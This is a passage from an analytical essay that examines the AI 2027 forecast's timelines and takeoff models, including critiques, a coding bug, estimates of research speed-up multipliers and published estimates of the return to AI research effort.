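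The 45 months come from dividing the first doubling time, 4.5 months, by 10%, so they don't depend on the starting horizon or the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user reran the forecast with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in mid-2026. On the accelerating curve alone, starting 60 billion times lower delays reaching Lifland's ten-year requirement by eight months.

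Lifland and his co-authors replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Their estimate of 4.5 months was for models with a 15-minute horizon. They argued that if doublings get easier as the horizon grows, doublings at a 15-nanosecond horizon must have been much harder, so the whole curve should shift later.

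This deals with the nanoseconds, but the date when the curve reaches infinity still depends on two uncertain numbers: the doubling time and how much each doubling shortens. Within the forecasters' own range for the doubling time, that date falls anywhere from May 2027 to October 2032. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last instead of 10%, the 45 months become 56. The original model treated the 10% as certain, though the May update added uncertainty about it. The team later said they hadn't spent much time considering other curves.

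AI 2027's best argument that growth in AI's time horizon will accelerate concerns AI that is better than people at everything. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so such an AI could complete a task of any length and its horizon would have no limit. If it arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. AI 2027 also argues that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. An improvement in planning would therefore help with all long tasks.

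titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier in this way. An amateur might get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience, and there is much less material to train an AI on. In the discussion under the critique, titotal added that late on the curve the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. AI speeding up its own research can't explain this, because the model counts that separately. Compute, data and staff would hardly change in five weeks either. The nearest thing to an answer in the December reply is that closely related skills tend to improve together, and therefore more suddenly.

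The argument from infinite horizons shows that growth probably has to accelerate eventually, but not that acceleration begins at 15 minutes, which the early dates depend on. Lifland guesses that acceleration becomes substantial when tasks take weeks to months. Suppose every doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Before counting any help from AI research, Jurkovic's requirement would take 44 months instead of 29, almost the same as with no acceleration. Lifland's would take 60 months instead of 37.

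Lifland accepts that the 10% rule is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He still used the same kind of curve in the replacement model because he found no better curve that was equally simple. He also came to think that he should have given acceleration more than 45%.

### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model into the past, which the forecasters hadn't done. It implied that in 2022 AI was multiplying the speed of research by about 0.6. In other words, researchers would have worked faster without it. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The accelerating curve also missed METR's past measurements badly once the model included these changes in research speed, while the exponential curve came closer.

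The forecasters later traced much of this to a bug in how the code filled in the years between 2025 and the superhuman coder. Lifland had meant the gain from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant percentage, but the code applied that growth to the whole multiplier. As the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5. With constant percentage growth, the gain at the halfway point should have been 0.87, making the multiplier 1.87, but the code got 3.06. Going backwards, the same error pushed the multiplier below 1, which the intended formula can't do.

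In Lifland's exponential case, 73 months of doublings plus four months for cost and speed make 77 months of progress at the 2024 pace. AI assistance shortens this to about 40 calendar months with the published formula and about 50 with the intended one. Across all the simulated runs, the correction moved his time-horizon median about nine months later.

It also reversed which curve fits past data better. The accelerating curve now fits METR's measurements much better and the exponential curve fits worse, especially for the earliest models. The forecasters attribute much of the good fit to luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the critique valuable but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

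Even a good match to METR's data would have been weak evidence, because curves with very different forecasts can fit it. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, the difference in fit was negligible. Yet one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months. METR's simpler trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, reaches Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A curve that levels off at ten hours also passes through the data but never reaches either requirement.

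### The unused fit and the published graph

The forecasters used the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench only as a guide, and entered their own estimates of when the benchmark would saturate into the simulation. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ended in November 2026. titotal objected to the manually entered dates and to the assumed ceiling of 2.0, because a curve fitted without a preset ceiling implied that AI had almost stopped improving on the benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo had the stronger argument about the ceiling, since METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0 and a limit of about 0.5 made no sense. But they agreed that the write-up should have been clearer about the manually entered dates, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

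The AI 2027 website also had a graph of the time horizon climbing to a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph showed a simplified curve that Lifland had drawn and hadn't found time to replace, though it looked like output from the forecasting model. Each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last, but the team later discovered that the code for the curve was also wrong. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both cited new AI models landing on the curve as support for the forecast, although Kokotajlo said it was much too early to call. The curve rose faster through 2025 than the forecasting model's typical path to March 2027, so the mistake made the new results look less favourable to the forecast than they were.

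The team chose the story's date before the timelines model existed. Kokotajlo explained in the discussion with titotal that they picked 2027 because it was his median when they were writing. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland says the timelines model was a large part of the reason. The model therefore moved Kokotajlo's estimate later, so it wasn't simply a way to justify his first guess.

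The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, all the corrections together moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal's advice was not to base life decisions on models like this one, and to look for plans that hold up however AI turns out. Lifland replied that people can't avoid guessing. Someone who starts law school is betting that the degree will pay off before AI changes the profession, whether or not they put a number on it. He is right about that, and a 30% chance is still high enough to matter for such a choice. But a median that moves by more than two years after a few months of outside checking is a poor basis for any plan that needs the date to be right.

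## How AI 2027 gets from coder to superintelligence

A superhuman coder can carry out any AI experiment quickly, but it may still be a poor judge of which experiments are worth running. In *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that a lab would need about a year to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence through better software alone. This assumes the coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story.

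AI 2027 places two milestones between the superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence (ASI). A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human at all of AI research, including choosing experiments, and has the same 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers as the superhuman coder. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above a company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. The forecasters count this distance in doublings, so if the best researcher is worth three median ones, a SIAR is worth nine of the best. ASI has the same kind of lead at every cognitive task, measured against professionals across a whole field instead of one company.

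### Turning human years into calendar months

For each gap between milestones, the forecasters imagine a lab that has just built the AI at the first milestone but can't use it as a researcher. The AI can still be the subject of experiments or generate training data, but people have to choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. The lab keeps the same staff and chips, and no training run may use noticeably more compute than the one that produced the AI. The forecasters estimate how many years this lab would need to reach the next milestone. They then divide that time by the progress multiplier, which grows as the AI improves.

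| Gap | Human-only years (median) | Multiplier at start and end | Geometric mean | Calendar years by hand | Calendar years in the simulation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to SAR | 4 | 5 and 25 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 and 250 | 79 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 and 2,000 | 707 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The simulation raises the multiplier exponentially between milestones, so a reasonable average is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two end values. For the first gap, that is the square root of 5 × 25, or about 11. Dividing four human years by 11 gives 0.36 calendar years, a little over four months. The same calculation gives 19/79, or 0.24 years, for the second gap and 95/707, or 0.13 years, for the third. The three gaps total 0.73 years, so the lab gets through 118 years of human research in just under nine months.

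In the simulation, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the coder. As in the timelines forecast, the median gaps don't add up exactly to the median total because the distributions are skewed. The simulation also links the early gaps to the later ones, so a run that starts slowly tends to stay slow.

If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same 118 years of research would take 23.6 calendar years. Nearly all the speed in this forecast therefore comes from the multiplier's growth from 5 to 2,000, and automated coding alone doesn't produce a fast takeoff.

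That growth also has to outpace the rising difficulty of the research. Each gap would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but the average multiplier grows seven- to ninefold, so each gap takes less time than the last. If the multiplier grew only fivefold, each gap would take about four months. With any less growth, takeoff would slow down as it went on.

A high multiplier doesn't guarantee rapid progress for long, because it compares AI's speed with that of humans facing the same remaining problems. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of training costs halving every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, they would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the good ideas ran out. If humans would run out of ideas in five to ten years, the AI would run out in 18 to 37 days. The takeoff forecast accounts for this in the human-only years, which is why they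 grow from 4 to 95.

The last gap, about two months in the simulation, is also shorter than many training runs. In the story, OpenBrain mostly avoids this problem by updating its models continuously instead of training new ones from scratch. The forecasters' group later updated its newer forecasting model to include the time needed to train AIs with new algorithms. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

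### The human-only years

The forecasters considered four possibilities for the first gap. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or close to one, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments that required no extra compute, which humans could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that it would need training that required more compute than the lab had, so researchers would first have to make their algorithms more efficient. They gave the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as learning from very little data or judging research that has no equivalent of a passing test.

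The forecasters thought humans would need about five years in each of the last two cases, with a range of 2 to 15. They reasoned that AI researchers had overcome similar barriers in years rather than decades, such as in the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which learns to play games from far less practice. They summarised all the cases except the 15% one as a median of four years.

The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns to research. The forecasters measure cumulative research in years of work at 2025 levels. They assume that ten such years produce an AI as good as a lab's median researcher and that five more produce a SAR, which raises the total by a factor of 1.5. A SIAR is twice as far above a SAR as a SAR is above the median researcher, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to 33.75. The difference is about 19 years.

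This result is very sensitive to the five-year estimate. If humans needed ten years to get from the median researcher to a SAR, the next gap would take them 60 years instead of 19. The forecasters' 80% range for the first step is 1 to 25 years, which by the same rule gives a range of about 2 to 390 years for the next. The central case also implies a return to research effort (r) of about 4, much higher than the 1.2 that Davidson had estimated by then.

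The forecasters guessed that the last jump, to superintelligence, would be about 1.5 times as large as the jump from SAR to SIAR. With median values, the rule gives about 80 human years, and the full simulation gives a median of 95. The 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million. They thought the upper end was probably too high, but that software progress could conceivably slow that much if a lab never got more compute for training.

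Lifland considers these human-only years the weakest part of the method. In his interview with Filan, episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he said it was hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the numbers, and Lifland extrapolated from these to the later milestones. The estimates may never be tested against real data, since no lab is likely to build a superhuman coder and then spend years doing research without it.

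### A multiplier of 5 for the coder

The estimate of a fivefold speedup in AI research depends on how a lab would reorganize its work once coding was about 100 times as fast. The forecasters estimated the effect of each change separately.

| What changes | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| The lab can give most of its chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Researchers find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
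| AI catches bugs beforehand and stops experiments that have already given an answer | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| The copies share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from giving more chips to the lab's most important team. Suppose that team has 20% of the chips. With human coders, giving it all of them would make it perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because many chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. If the code takes almost no time to write, the next experiment can start as soon as the last one ends, and the team can go about five times as fast.

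The effects multiply to 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and the forecasters settled on 5. In the story, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 4 when it arrives. Steve Newman objects in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* that engineers do much besides writing code, and that even automating 80% of their work wouldn't make AI research anywhere near five times as fast.

### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

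Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods to get the multiplier of 25. The first extended the list above to include the benefits of better research taste and more thought about each experiment. It gave a multiplier of 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. This felt too high to them, so they set it aside and relied on the other two methods.

Lists like this probably overestimate the speedup because the gains overlap. For example, a lab that picks better experiments has fewer bad ones to stop early. The coder's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of list, so it may also be too high, and the forecasters mention this as a reason to lower it. But the total time doesn't depend much on that number. With a multiplier of 2 instead of 5, the first gap would take 0.57 years instead of 0.36, a delay of two and a half months.

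The second method started by supposing that every researcher at the lab worked 30 times as fast. They would then have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time, so the forecasters needed to know how much this would slow them down.

The forecasters used two informal polls. Six AI safety researchers on Slack estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. In a Twitter poll about having ten times as much compute, the median of 185 responses was somewhere between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. The Slack group's median for that question was only 1.18, so their work seemed to depend less on compute than the Twitter respondents' work did. The forecasters assumed that frontier researchers depend on compute more than either group, so they lowered the 60% to 40%.

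AI 2027 then extends its 40% estimate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and gets 22%. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency is about 7 times the progress. The formula it gives for this step actually produces 26%, which would make it nearly 8 times. Lowering the poll's 60% to 40% matters more, since 60% would have given about 14 times.

The forecasters multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI would lack the variety of a human team. This gave 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

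The 2.5 comes from the forecasters' survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how many times faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Before seeing the answers, the forecasters guessed 4 times faster. The median answer was 6.25 times. Because a real company already has some of its best researchers, they counted only half the doublings in that gain, which meant taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

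The third method used interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Compute would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies wouldn't use any of the compute for experiments. One researcher thought ten years of progress would then take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three.

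Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised the answers as a speed-up of about 5. They doubled this because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from compute, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for researcher quality. The result was 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the product was about 14, which was also higher than their overall estimate of 5.

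The forecasters were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the figure of 2.5 from the survey of eight friends. Without it, each would give about 10. The samples are also small and probably biased in the same direction. Forethought drew its five interviewees from existing professional networks and thought they best represented researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

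### How far research taste can go

Beyond the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the forecast depends mostly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. More coding helps little because the lab has a limited number of chips to run experiments on, but better taste gets more out of each experiment.

The median answer in the survey of eight was that taste alone would make a company of its best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of its median ones. A SIAR is two steps of that size above the best researcher, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The forecasters thought the next jump would be about a quarter larger on a log scale, which would multiply the 250 by nearly 18. They reduced that factor to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives superintelligence a multiplier of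 2,000.

These numbers require taste to improve far beyond the human range. The forecasters think the best possible AI could make research at least 1,000 times as fast as top humans can, just by choosing better experiments. Their main argument is that differences between people don't seem to shrink near the top. They guess that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the company's best researcher is about three times better again. If human ability were close to a ceiling, the best researchers should be more alike.

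AI 2027 also suggests that a much larger human population, perhaps that of a million Earths, would include someone with about ten times the research taste of anyone alive, and that this person would be roughly as good as a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds, and an AI could have a larger network than a brain or a better way of learning.

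It would be a strange coincidence if today's best researcher were at the limit, but we can't infer from this whether the limit is 3 or 1,000 times higher. The forecasters call their own reasoning highly speculative.

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much room there is to get better at choosing experiments. One said that random noise in results limits how good anyone can be at it, and that past experiments are a limited guide to what to try next. Another thought that a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest, so an AI that found more of those could gain a great deal. Both could be right, since choosing well could be very valuable even if no one can do it reliably.

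The date of superintelligence depends heavily on whether the multiplier keeps rising past 25. If it rose to 25 as forecast and then stopped, the last two gaps would take 114/25 years, or just over four and a half. Takeoff would then take almost five years by the hand calculation, instead of nine months.

More recent tests of AI's research taste have given mixed results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and humans were estimated to agree with each other 77% of the time. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports early results from P-Zero Research in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. These tests can show whether AI taste has reached the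 human range, but not how far AI could exceed it.

### From June 2027 to after 2100

The median dates hide an enormous range, especially for the later milestones. All of them assume a superhuman coder in March 2027.

| Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

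In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the takeoff forecast's median. AI 2027 says the year's progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, it would take about five years, but the takeoff forecast gives at least a 10% chance that superintelligence takes more than 70 years.

That long tail comes partly from the assumption that training compute never grows. Over several decades a lab would almost certainly get more chips, so a delay until after 2100 is less likely than in the simulation. But the simulation leaves out a major source of uncertainty by giving each multiplier a single fixed value. The low end of the second method's range was 8, about a third of its central estimate. If all the multipliers were a third as large, the hand-calculated takeoff would last 2.2 years.

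FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) reports forecasts of slower progress. Four professional forecasters gave a combined median of 0.55 years from coder to SAR, compared with 0.3 in the main forecast. Three of them estimated one year from SAR to SIAR, again compared with 0.3, assuming the SAR arrived in 2027.

Their median for the second gap was 11.5 years of human-only research, compared with 19 in the main forecast. Covering 11.5 years of research in one calendar year requires AI to speed up research by an average factor of about 12, while the main forecast has about 79. These factors are rough because they come from dividing one median by another, but the disagreement seems to be mostly about how much AI speeds up research.

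FutureSearch doubted the AI 2027 timetable for several reasons. Real experiments can take weeks or months, and researchers need to know a lot about their organisation and colleagues to make good decisions. Leading labs might also put their resources into consumer products instead of AI for internal research, and slower progress would give governments more time to step in. A lab that used its chips to serve customers could have a slow takeoff even if every technical estimate in the forecast were right.

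In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They had split the parameters between them for lack of time, and if the result represents one person's view, it is closer to Kokotajlo's. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of about two years from full coding automation to superintelligence, with roughly a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. He was starting from a somewhat weaker AI than the superhuman coder.

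### Why an early coder implies a fast takeoff

The forecast of about a year applies only if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland think most barriers that could prevent a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would also prevent a superhuman coder that year. For example, if AI needed a fundamentally new way of learning, the coder would probably be late too. By assuming the coder arrives on time, they also assume that many of those barriers don't exist.

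Lifland gave a related reason in the AXRP interview. If labs automate coding within a year, they must have needed relatively little extra compute and algorithmic progress to do it, which suggests that the remaining steps to superintelligence will also need relatively little. If automating coding took another decade, that would suggest the remaining steps will need more, though Kokotajlo suspects that the compute built up by then might outweigh this.

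The argument is weaker for barriers that affect research but not coding. A coding model can run its program and see whether it works, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good one. An early coder might therefore arrive because coding is unusually easy to train, which would be little evidence about research taste. The forecasters' 30% case for a scientific obstacle includes this difference between code and research.

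Someone whose median date for a superhuman coder is 2032 therefore needs a new estimate of takeoff for a world in which the coder took that long, rather than simply adding a year. The story's timetable requires both an early coder and a fast takeoff. If the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is about 30%, as in Lifland's corrected time-horizon model, and takeoff from such an early coder has a median of 13 months, the chance of both an early coder and a takeoff at least that fast is about 15%.

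## When automated research speeds itself up

The research multiplier in AI 2027 climbs to 2,000, based on the forecasters' judgment of how high it would be at each milestone. A growth equation from economics can also be used to assess whether progress would keep accelerating. The answer depends on two numbers, both of which researchers have tried to estimate from the history of AI.

The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

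dA/dt = A¹⁻ᵇ × Eˡ

*A* is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *l* is the return to labour. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if *l* is 1, but raises it by only 41% if *l* is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

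growth rate = Eˡ ÷ Aᵇ

If *b* is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. A lab that wants steady growth therefore has to keep hiring.

Full automation changes where the researchers come from. If better software halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher, a lab can run twice as many on the same chips. Research labour then rises in proportion to software quality, so *E* = *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the growth rate gives

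growth rate = kˡ × Aˡ⁻ᵇ

Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2ˡ and the harder ideas divide it by 2ᵇ. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if *l* is larger than *b*, and more time if *l* is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = *l*/*b* is the return to research effort.

This ratio can also be measured if research labour and software quality have both grown at steady rates. For Eˡ ÷ Aᵇ to stay constant, *l* times the growth rate of labour must equal *b* times the growth rate of software quality, so *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of labour. If a field's software quality doubled twice while its research labour doubled once, *r* is 2.

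The step *E* = *k* × *A* is exact only for savings in the cost of running a model. Better training methods mostly make a lab's automated researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the efficiency version describes a "labour explosion", with ever more copies of the same researcher, rather than a growth in intelligence. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI smarter.

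### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with *l* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. These are averages over three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference between them is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

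4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table compares this with the results for two lower values of *r*, with *b* still at 1.01.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
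| 0.7 | 23% longer | 2 years | 9 years |

Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, but how quickly depends on the difference between *l* and *b*. An *r* of 0.7 could also come from *l* = 1.4 and *b* = 2, in which case nine doublings would take 30 years.

This is a problem for the example, because Ho and Whitfill trust their estimates of *r* more than their estimates of its two parts. They consider it unrealistic for *l* to exceed 1, and a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If *l* were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, progress would still speed up very quickly, becoming ten times as fast in about 23 months instead of 17.

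All the later doublings in the first row take a total of about 19 months, at which point the equation makes software quality infinite. This can't happen, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so many calculations a second. As software approaches the best possible use of those chips, *r* has to fall below 1. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. He compares the equation to exponential growth, which can describe the start of a process very well even though the process eventually levels off. If software can improve by many OOMs before reaching its limits, the equation could still be right about the most important part of the process.

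### Estimates of *r*

Most attempts to measure *r* build on work at Epoch AI. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at 0.83 for computer chess. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, summarises the 2024 results as about 1.25 across several kinds of software. Google DeepMind's safety paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same evidence as compatible with runaway growth but not conclusive.

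Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the rate of software improvement with the growth of research effort in several fields and found ratios from 1 to 4. AI 2027 implies a value of about 4, at the top of that range. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, later settled on 1.2, using data from computer vision.

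Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field. They had only an average rate of improvement for software, not yearly figures, which is one reason their intervals are so wide.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and comes closest to measuring how many automated researchers a lab could run. It relies mainly on how fast the compute needed to run a model has fallen, holding its score on hard science questions fixed. Pooling this with three estimates based on training gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, so *r* is 1.07.

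| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
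| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. Eth and Davidson and Davidson and Houlden both drew heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, and Ho and Whitfill used Epoch's 2024 statistical method. The lowest value is also for chess programs, which have the best data because ratings track their strength over time. But chess programs have little in common with language models, for which Ho and Whitfill's whole interval is above 1.

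Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. In the model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, but efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

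Published rates of software progress differ enough to change the answer. Dividing Chan and colleagues' newer figure for training efficiency, a doubling every 4.5 months, by Tadepalli's rate of staff growth would make *r* about 2.1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that all software improvements together amount to tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.7. They also warn that the compute used to train models since 2024 is uncertain, and these rates depend on it.

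### Gains that needed bigger computers

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so they are a good guide to a software intelligence explosion only if the same software gains would have happened without the extra chips.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with modern components, then put the older components back and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together, the changes they tested improved efficiency by a factor of less than 10. When they added estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested, the total was still less than 100.

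Gundlach and colleagues next compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks they replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the trend gives an advantage of about 350 times. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data also mattered more at large scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude.

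The 350-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiment, whose largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The figure would shrink if someone found a better way to train large LSTMs, which few people have tried to do.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates from these results that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Halving the rate of software progress also halves *r*, which would lower Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models from 1.89 to just under 1.

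That calculation is probably too pessimistic for a leading lab, whose compute would level off far above 10¹⁸ operations. If its automated researchers discovered something as good as the transformer, they would get the large-scale benefit immediately, but it wouldn't keep growing the way the transformer's did as labs bought more chips. They might also overlook such a method, since one that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

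The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues took a series of increasingly large transformers with one modern improvement and found efficiency growth of about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same models show no growth relative to ordinary transformers, because the improvement doubles efficiency at every size. Someone who estimated *r* from the first comparison would conclude that research was producing large gains in years when nobody had found anything new.

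Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data instead of new algorithms. It also suggests that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of total software progress by nearly a factor of ten. If progress has mostly come from better data, automated researchers will need to produce better data as well as new algorithms. They could filter existing data or write new practice problems, but it is unclear how much progress this would bring.

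### Counting researchers by their papers

Research effort is no easier to measure than software progress. Ho and Whitfill count papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the counts as counts of authors. These counts leave out work that a field borrows from other fields. For example, transformers use connections that skip over layers of the network, an idea that language researchers took from computer vision. Labs also use ideas from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would lower the measured growth in total effort and raise *r*.

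To avoid relying on papers, Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. Counting both as research inputs gives an *r* just under 1. They calculate that if compute for experiments stopped growing, all their estimates would fall by about two-thirds, which would put even the one for language models well below 1.

Other omissions could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, so they miss gains from post-training and better tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. If talent matters more than numbers, making AI smarter could speed up research much more than the equation implies. But intelligence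 may have improved more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

Even a perfect estimate of *r* would describe a world in which research effort grew about as fast as it has so far. Economists developed the equation for economies growing by a few per cent a year. It also puts no limit on how many researchers a lab can use at once, a flaw that Trammell criticised. His alternative equation includes a limit that rises only as the software improves, but it is harder to fit to the data.

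### A burst without an explosion

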